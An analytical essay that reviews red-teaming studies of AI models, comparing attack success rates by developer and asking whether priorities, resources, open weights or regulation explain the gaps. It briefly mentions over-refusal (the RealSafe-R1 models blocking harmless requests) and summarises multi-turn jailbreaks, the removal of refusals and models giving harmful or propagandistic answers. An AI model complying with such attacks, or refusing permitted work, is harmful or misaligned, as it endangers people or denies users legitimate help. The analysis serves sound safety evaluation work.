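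Small samples make these comparisons unreliable. In their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Cisco's claim about laboratory priorities

Unlike most testers, Cisco has attributed differences in safety to developers' priorities. For the company, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 single messages from a private collection. They also ran conversations of about five to ten turns, using five strategies to pursue 96 harmful aims. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, served as the attacker and judged the answers.

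The last column of the table summarises what the researchers took from each developer's published documents.

| Model | ASR, single message | ASR, several turns | What the developer's documents say on safety, according to Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | No moderation mechanisms |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% | Leaves developers to tailor safety; took steps against malicious retraining |
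| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 86.2% | Not acknowledged |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | Not acknowledged |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% | Took steps against malicious retraining |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.4% | 48.4% | Tested safety and saw "room for improvement" |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% | Took steps against malicious retraining |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% | "Rigorous safety protocols"; took steps against malicious retraining |

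Chang and colleagues write in their abstract that laboratory priorities "significantly influence resilience", but elsewhere say, more cautiously, that developers' approaches "may factor into" it. They looked at what the companies had written as well as at the scores, so their reasoning isn't circular. The documents partly match the results. Attacks over several turns succeeded 86% of the time on average against models from the three developers that Cisco says did not acknowledge safety in their technical reports (Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). The average was 52% for the four developers that described steps against malicious retraining.

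But Meta is one of those four, and its model did about as badly as Alibaba's. Cisco explains this by describing Meta as focused on capability, which shows how easily someone who already knows the scores can interpret a company's documents to match them. A technical report is also a weak measure of effort, because a company can leave out safety work it has done or write about safety while doing little.

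Size could also explain the best result, since the Google model has only one billion parameters. Cisco credits Google with investing in safeguards that last through a conversation, but its only evidence is the score and Google's general statements. Four of the eight models have their size in their names, and among those four the attack success rate rises with size: 26% at one billion parameters, 40% at 20 billion, 86% at 32 billion and 87% at 70 billion. Size can't explain everything, since DeepSeek's V3.1 is much larger than Qwen3-32B and did slightly better. But with only one model from each developer, the study can't separate a developer's priorities from model size. Chang and colleagues recommended comparing different sizes from the same family in future work.

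### Fifteen closed models

Cisco's next study, in May 2026, is better suited to the question because it includes several models from most developers. Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies, using 2,006 single messages per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows how often the multi-turn attacks succeeded.

| Developer | ASR over several turns, by model | Average |
|---|---|---|
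| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 11.2%, Sonnet 4.5 13.0%, Sonnet 4.6 13.4%, Haiku 4.5 13.5%, Opus 4.6 16.2% | 13.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini 12.2%, GPT-5.4 Nano 12.6%, GPT-5.2 23.5%, GPT-5.4 24.7% | 18.2% |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite 7.9%, Nova Lite 28.9%, Nova Micro 30.9% | 22.5% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning 43.5%, without reasoning 88.3% | 65.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro 73.4% | 73.4% |

The averages are not Cisco's but a calculation from its figures. The same figures let us work out how much of the variation lies between developers rather than among the models of one developer:

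share between developers = Σ *n_d*(*m_d* − *m*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *m*)²

Here *xᵢ* is each model's rate, *m* is the average of all 15, *n_d* is the number of models from developer *d*, and *m_d* is their average rate. The result is 81%. Some of that would appear by luck, because any grouping produces some differences between groups. Sorting 15 models at random into five groups gives 29% on average, so 81% is high.

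The figure depends heavily on two companies. Without Google and xAI, the share between developers falls to 25%, compared with 18% expected by chance. Cisco's data on conversations of several turns therefore show that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok did badly, but they show very little about how the other three developers compare. Google's result also undermines Cisco's earlier explanation for Gemma, because if Google's priorities made its smallest model hard to attack, they should also have given its flagship some protection.

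Developers differ much more consistently on single messages. All five Claude models, from the cheap Haiku to the expensive Opus, had attack success rates between 2.2% and 3.6%. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) attributes the 3.6% to Opus 4.6, so one of Anthropic's strongest models had the highest rate of the five, by a tiny margin. The rates were 2.7% for GPT-5.4, 4.7% for GPT-5.2, about 18% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 24% and 34% for the two settings of Grok. Amazon's three models had rates of about 34%, 64% and 65%, calculated from the changes Cisco reports between its two tests.

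Anthropic's models differ in capability, but their safety scores differed by less than two points, while Anthropic's and Amazon's models were at least 30 points apart. Cisco didn't measure capability, and Amazon's models may well have been weaker than most of the others. But Haiku is also the small model in its family, and it did as well as Opus. On this test, the safety score follows the developer far more closely than the model's place in the developer's range.

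Cisco's introduction suggests that single-message tests such as HarmBench are suspect because safety benchmarks often track capability, citing Ren and colleagues. But Ren and colleagues found only weak or negative correlations between HarmBench scores and capability in chat models. Cisco's own data supports a better argument, that the two kinds of test rank models differently. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would think Gemini 3 Pro far safer than Nova 2 Lite.

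The developer can't explain the difference between Grok 4.1 Fast's results with reasoning mode on and off. The success rate over several turns was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on, a difference of 44.83 points. The difference was smaller on single messages, where the rate was 34% with reasoning off and 24% with it on. This setting, which the customer chooses, made more difference than the gap between Anthropic's average and OpenAI's.

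The result supports the idea that capability can help, because reasoning generally makes a model better at hard tasks and the company was the same in both tests. Reasoning might also have helped in a narrower way, by letting Grok detect where a conversation was heading or check its refusal policy. xAI's own tests of the related Grok 4.1 found slightly more harmful answers to plain requests with reasoning on than with it off, so the benefit may be limited to some kinds of attack. Reasoning during use also differs from reasoning training, which weakened refusals in several small models.

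### Do weak models resist, or do they just fail?

Some of the best safety scores in these studies belong to weak or small models. Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's lighter models, had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 models. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had about half the rate of the full GPT-5.4, and Gemma 3 1B scored best among the open-weight models. A multi-turn attack requires the model to remember earlier turns and combine information from them. A weak model might fail to do this and produce nothing harmful, without ever refusing.

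A simplified formula separates the two possibilities:

ASR = *f* × *c*

where *f* is the chance that the model can follow the attack well enough to give a harmful answer, and *c* is the chance that it complies if it can. Suppose that a weak model follows 30% of attacks and complies with 80% of those, while a strong model follows 96% and complies with 25%. Both have an ASR of 24%, but only the strong model has decent safeguards. If the weak model's successor is better at following conversations and its safety tuning stays the same, its ASR could rise to nearly 80%.

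The clearest evidence of this comes from Ren and colleagues' base models, which had not been through the developers' safety tuning. There was therefore little reason to expect the weaker ones to refuse more often than the stronger ones. Yet weaker base models got much higher safety scores, with a correlation of −0.66 between capability and safety on plain requests, most likely because they often failed to produce a coherent harmful answer. HarmBench should reduce this problem by counting a bad attempt at a harmful task as a success for the attacker, but it still doesn't count incoherent text. In chat models the correlation was only −0.18, perhaps because later training had taught even the weak ones to follow requests.

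Llama 3.1 8B's safety score is also suspect. The model had the best AgentHarm score of Wang and colleagues' 18 models, but was second from the bottom at resisting instructions planted by an attacker. It also labelled nearly all harmless behaviour as unsafe in R-Judge. A model that often fails to complete tasks with software tools could easily produce this combination of results, but one with good judgement would be unlikely to.

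Strong refusals are also unlikely to explain Gemma's and Nova 2 Lite's low rates over several turns. Gemma gave way to 15% of single messages, slightly more than the average for the eight open-weight models, and Nova 2 Lite gave way to 34%. However, Cisco used different requests in the two kinds of test, and Nova 2 Lite may be better at refusing the ones that came up in conversations. Small size doesn't guarantee a low rate either. Nova Micro and Nova Lite had rates of around 30% over several turns, and Haiku was no harder to attack than Anthropic's larger models.

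Testers could settle the question with fairly little extra work by counting refusals separately from answers that are merely useless, and by running harmless conversations with the same structure as the attacks to measure how well each model follows them. AgentHarm's software already records refusals, but its main score leaves them out. Without such data, a correlation between capability and ASR mixes a model's growing ability to do harm with any change in its willingness to do it. Capable models could be getting better at refusing and still show no improvement, because they are also better at carrying out the requests they accept.

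## Is the difference priority, resources or something else about the developer?

People often use circular reasoning to infer a developer's priorities from its model's safety score, as Polyakov did with Grok 3, FAR.AI did with weak security in general, and Cisco did with Google's Gemma.

We can only learn whether a developer's effort matters from a measure of effort that someone could apply without seeing any test results. A developer must be able to rate high on that measure and still have an unsafe model. If we instead call every developer whose model scores below 50 careless, carelessness will match low scores perfectly, even if the scores came from tossing coins.

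### What could count as effort

One possible difference is whether the developer has published a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and the French company Mistral have not. Whether a company has a framework is easy to check, but it's a poor guide to how its models behave. Hundreds of FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked broadly on Grok 4.5 even though xAI has a framework, and GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack in CAISI's final test even though Z.ai doesn't. Frameworks mostly concern extreme risks, and a company can write one without training a model to refuse anything.

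By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding. But in July FAR.AI found no jailbreak that worked broadly on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A company can evidently weaken or drop a pledge to pause while its everyday work on refusals stays strong.

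Testing before release is closer to real safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a C+ for risk assessment, xAI a D- and DeepSeek an F. The grades mainly reflect whether a company checks for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders examine its work, not how well it trains refusals, and they depend on what companies disclose.

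The number of people working on safety would be a more direct measure. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and its reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated teams. These are impressions rather than headcounts, and a developer may have a safety team but ignore its advice.

External auditors may provide better records, since they could in principle see budgets, staff lists and unpublished tests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's "SI Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. However, an American deadline may not do much to give auditors access to DeepSeek's records.

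### Two outside ratings

The Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts divided up the areas, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

This score is not fully independent of safety tests. One of the six areas, "Current Harms", has nine indicators, and four of them are results on safety benchmarks. If the six areas varied equally and had nothing to do with each other, the overall score would still have a correlation with any one of them of

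1/√6 ≈ 0.41

Anyone who used the overall score to predict safety tests could therefore find a modest correlation that the index's design had created. The remedy is to take "Current Harms" out:

score without "Current Harms" = (6 × overall score − "Current Harms" score) / 5

The published letter grades show only a range for each company's "Current Harms" score. For xAI, an F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, so its score on the other five areas is between about 0.64 and 0.78. The table shows the same calculation for all nine companies, next to their scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which runs from 0 to 100.

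| Company | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index without "Current Harms" | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 2.6 | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2.3 | 35 |
| Google | C (2.01) | 2.0 | 41 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 1.4 | 31 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | 0.7 | Not rated |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | 0.6–0.7 | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 0.6–0.8 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 0.4 | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 0.3–0.4 | 16–18 |

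The Safety Index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C is probably right, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Without the "Current Harms" category, where the reviewers criticised xAI for Grok's images of undressed people, xAI scores about the same as Z.ai and Alibaba. DeepSeek is near the bottom with or without that category.

The Safety Index has other weaknesses as a measure of effort. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how open the companies were with the institute, which admits that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The indicators also include answering the survey and endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until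 scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to endorse that statement and still train its models to refuse harmful requests.

The Transparency Index measures something narrower. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Many of the questions, such as how much energy training used or what the company's web crawler is called, have no bearing on refusals. DeepSeek's and xAI's scores come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The exact scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come from a news site, Aigazine, but they are consistent with the group average that Wan and colleagues report.

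DeepSeek's score for R1 doesn't show whether the company tested the model's safety. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a point for listing the risks it considered and another for saying that it used reinforcement learning to reduce them, but none for publishing risk tests at release, naming outside testers or showing how much the training helped. Those zeros are fair, but DeepSeek did test R1's safety, as its own report on the model shows, though that report includes results from three months after the release.

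Transparency is also a poor predictor of how a model behaves. DeepSeek, scored on R1, and OpenAI, scored on o3, finished three points apart in the index. But in the FlagEval tests, the updated R1 gave about five times as many harmful answers to plain requests as o3.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. They infer this from how widely the scores vary, so their argument is partly circular in the same way. They also found that companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher. DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic did not prepare reports, yet Anthropic outscored both Google and OpenAI.

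### Do the ratings match the test results?

Cisco's 2025 test of open-weight models included a model from seven of the nine companies in the Safety Index, so we can roughly check whether the index's ratings match the test results. The rank correlation between the companies' index scores and their models' resistance to attack is 0.71, both for single harmful messages and for attacks over several turns. If the ratings were unrelated to the test results, a correlation at least this high would occur about one time in 20. Leaving "Current Harms" out of the index barely changes the order of the seven companies, so the index's benchmarks can't be the main reason for the correlation.

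This is better evidence for the claim about effort than any single failure, because the reviewers graded mostly documents and company conduct, but it covers only seven companies. Meta had the third-highest rating but came fifth on single messages and sixth on longer conversations. Z.ai had a lower rating than Meta, but its model did much better on both.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. The reviewers graded the companies in June 2026, well after the tested models came out. They surely knew which companies had a bad reputation, and that may have influenced their grades for governance or risk assessment. The companies at the top of the ranking also tend to be richer than those at the bottom, so we can't tell from the correlation whether safety scores follow a company's priorities or its budget.

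### Money, staff and time

A simple formula shows how the two differ:

safety effort = total resources × share spent on safety

A developer's priority on safety is the share of its resources that it devotes to safety. Suppose one company has 2,000 staff and assigns 2% of them to safety, while another has 200 and assigns 10%. The first has 40 people working on safety and the second has 20. By this measure, the second company gives safety higher priority, but it may well produce the less safe model. We would need to know these shares to separate priority from resources, and none of the ratings includes them.

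Some evidence suggests that neither a developer's age nor its resources explain the bad scores well. DeepSeek and xAI started in 2023, eight years after OpenAI, so they had less time to build up data and experience. But Anthropic is also much younger than OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory, and it has the best rating. Alibaba is far bigger than Z.ai, but their ratings are almost identical. Google and Amazon have more money than nearly anyone, yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro did badly against Cisco's attacks over several turns, and Amazon's models did badly on single messages.

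So money doesn't guarantee a good safety score, and whether a lack of it caused a bad one depends on the kind of failure. For plain harmful requests, a shortage of money is a weak excuse, since any company that can train a model like R1 can afford the small amount of extra training that worked on the distilled versions. A shortage of time or knowledge is a better excuse for the original R1, which came out before those repairs were public.

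V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released more than a year after R1, refused all of FAR.AI's plain requests, so DeepSeek apparently fixed R1's failures on such requests. We would expect this if those failures came from a lack of time or knowledge, but also if DeepSeek had started to care more about safety.

Resisting jailbreaks, by contrast, takes people who keep looking for new attacks, further training each time they find one, and filters that run on every conversation. A small company could run short of all three, which is a plausible explanation for why DeepSeek's V4-Pro complied with nearly every jailbroken request. That explanation is less plausible for xAI, which had the staff to filter biological requests and could probably have done more about explosives and hacking.

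### Do open weights explain the gap?

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and OpenAI mostly doesn't, so openness could explain the difference in their safety scores. Tests run on the weights alone leave out the developer's filter. A developer also can't fix a model that people have already downloaded. And because users can train the refusals away, a developer may see little point in working hard on them.

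But openness can't explain the large differences among open-weight models. Cisco's 2025 test covered only open-weight models, and the success rate of multi-turn attacks ranged from 26% to 93%. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted attacks much better than DeepSeek's models in Cisco's test and, most likely, in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on biology and apparently on hijacking. Closed weights don't guarantee safety, as Grok and Amazon's Nova models show.

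Open-weight developers nevertheless do badly in the Safety Index. Of the five lowest-ranked companies, all except xAI are known for publishing weights. (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* mistakenly swaps two of the companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.) Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its way of developing models. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey.

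Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company stops customers from training a model's safeguards away, which is close to impossible once the weights are public. But Mistral got an F for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and openness doesn't prevent a company from doing better on any of these. A company with open models can still test them before release, publish the results and protect employees who report problems.

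The Transparency Index also shows that open-weight developers differ widely in how transparent they are. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

Openness might still matter indirectly. If DeepSeek did less safety tuning because it expected users to remove it, openness would explain why safety was a low priority. But OpenAI faced the same incentive with gpt-oss and still trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

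### Political censorship

DeepSeek's models avoid or slant some subjects, which suggests that the company could shape their behaviour when it wanted to. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Like the hijacking ratio, this ratio doesn't show how common the problem was.

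CAISI published some of the actual rates when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It asked each model questions and measured the average share of the party's talking points that the answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Kimi's share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish and Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which NIST called the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. CAISI had added questions since its DeepSeek evaluation, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ratio.

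CAISI calls this censorship, but agreeing with a government's claims is different from refusing to discuss them. A model could pick up the claims from Chinese texts in its pre-training data, without any decision by the developer. Either that or deliberate training aimed at Chinese users and regulators would explain why Kimi agreed with the claims much more often in Chinese, so the difference between languages doesn't show whether the developer intended it. CAISI also didn't measure how often the American models repeat the US government's claims.

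DeepSeek's update of R1 is stronger evidence. CAISI also tested the original R1, so if R1-0528 was the most censored model it tested, DeepSeek seems to have made R1 more censored within about four months. A company is unlikely to replace most of a model's pre-training text in such an update, so later training is the more likely cause, although the effect could have been accidental.

DeepSeek's rules also give political content a prominent place. The user agreement quoted by Stanford CRFM bars users from prompting the chatbot to break the law and lists examples. The list begins with opposing the basic principles of the constitution, then covers subverting state power, overthrowing the socialist system and damaging the honour of the state. Violence and terrorism come eighth, in the same item as gambling and pornography. A separate set of terms of use lists hateful content, sexual content, harm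 to children and instructions for crimes, but does not mention socialism or the state.

DeepSeek may have been able to train refusals and chosen to aim them at politics instead of weapons. The study of R1 on risky Chinese questions, in which the model gave no harmful answers, supports this. But political questions may also be easier to train for, because they tend to involve a limited set of names, dates and events that a keyword list can catch, whereas people can ask for help with a crime in endless ways. The tests also differ in difficulty, since CAISI seems to have asked its political questions plainly, while R1-0528's 94% failure rate came from requests with a jailbreak attached.

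Huawei's version of R1 supports this alternative. Huawei reported that the model resisted common harmful requests, including politically sensitive ones, much less well when users disguised them. If disguises also defeat political refusals, DeepSeek's political training is no evidence that the company could have made R1 resistant to jailbreaks. A direct test would try the same jailbreaks on the same model, using both political questions and requests about weapons.

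The political results make R1's failures on plain requests harder to excuse. If DeepSeek could train a model to avoid sensitive politics when asked directly, it could probably have trained it to refuse more plain harmful requests too. But DeepSeek's control over political answers seems limited, since R1-0528 agreed with only about a quarter of the party's talking points.

The priority may have been the government's, given China's rules on "core socialist values". DeepSeek and Moonshot AI work under the same laws, and their models scored about the same in Chinese on CAISI's political test. DeepSeek and Z.ai also share those laws, but their models differed on biology and hijacking, where the law may be less demanding. This pattern is consistent with regulation setting the target for political content and leaving developers to choose for themselves on biology and hijacking, but the evidence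 covers only a few companies. The Future of Life Institute similarly attributes the ratings of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation and not to the companies' own leadership on safety.

### The case for lighter restrictions

Some developers may have light safeguards because they think models should refuse less, which is reasonable, particularly for open-weight research models. Making a model refuse more risks blocking harmless requests, as happened with the smaller RealSafe-R1 models. Researchers who design proteins or look for software flaws need models that will discuss dangerous subjects. A developer that releases weights also doesn't know who will use them. A hospital, a security company and a school need different limits, and each can add its own.

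Supporters of open models also care about who controls them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. They own their models instead of renting them, and nobody can withdraw them. Mozilla argues for openness, not for weak refusals, but if users should be free to adapt a model, it's natural to let them decide what it refuses. And since skilled attackers can remove refusals, the refusals may mostly get in the way of honest users.

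The best reply is that most people never change the defaults. Removing refusals takes some skill and effort, but people who have neither can use a model that already answers plain requests for help with a crime. The businesses that are supposed to add their own limits may not bother. DeepSeek advised them to build a filter like its own but had no way to make them.

The defence that researchers need unrestricted models also fits R1 and Grok badly. Their developers offered both to the public as ordinary chatbots, and Grok was built into a social network. Researchers' needs are a good reason to give them such a model, but not much of a reason to give it to everyone.

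DeepSeek did not claim to want a permissive model either. Its terms of use forbid people to generate instructions for a criminal offence, and it trained R1 with a reward for safe answers. When R1 gave such instructions anyway, DeepSeek had failed at something it had tried to do. xAI could more plausibly say that it chose lighter restrictions, because it openly says that it avoids restricting legitimate uses, but it also told Grok to refuse requests with clear criminal intent. A developer that had chosen lighter restrictions could list the harms it had decided not to prevent and show that its model refused to help with the rest.

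If a developer deliberately allowed some answers that the usual tests count as harmful, its low safety score would reflect its priorities but wouldn't be a sign of neglect. The tests don't distinguish between the two, because they count every harmful answer the same way, whether or not the developer meant to allow it.
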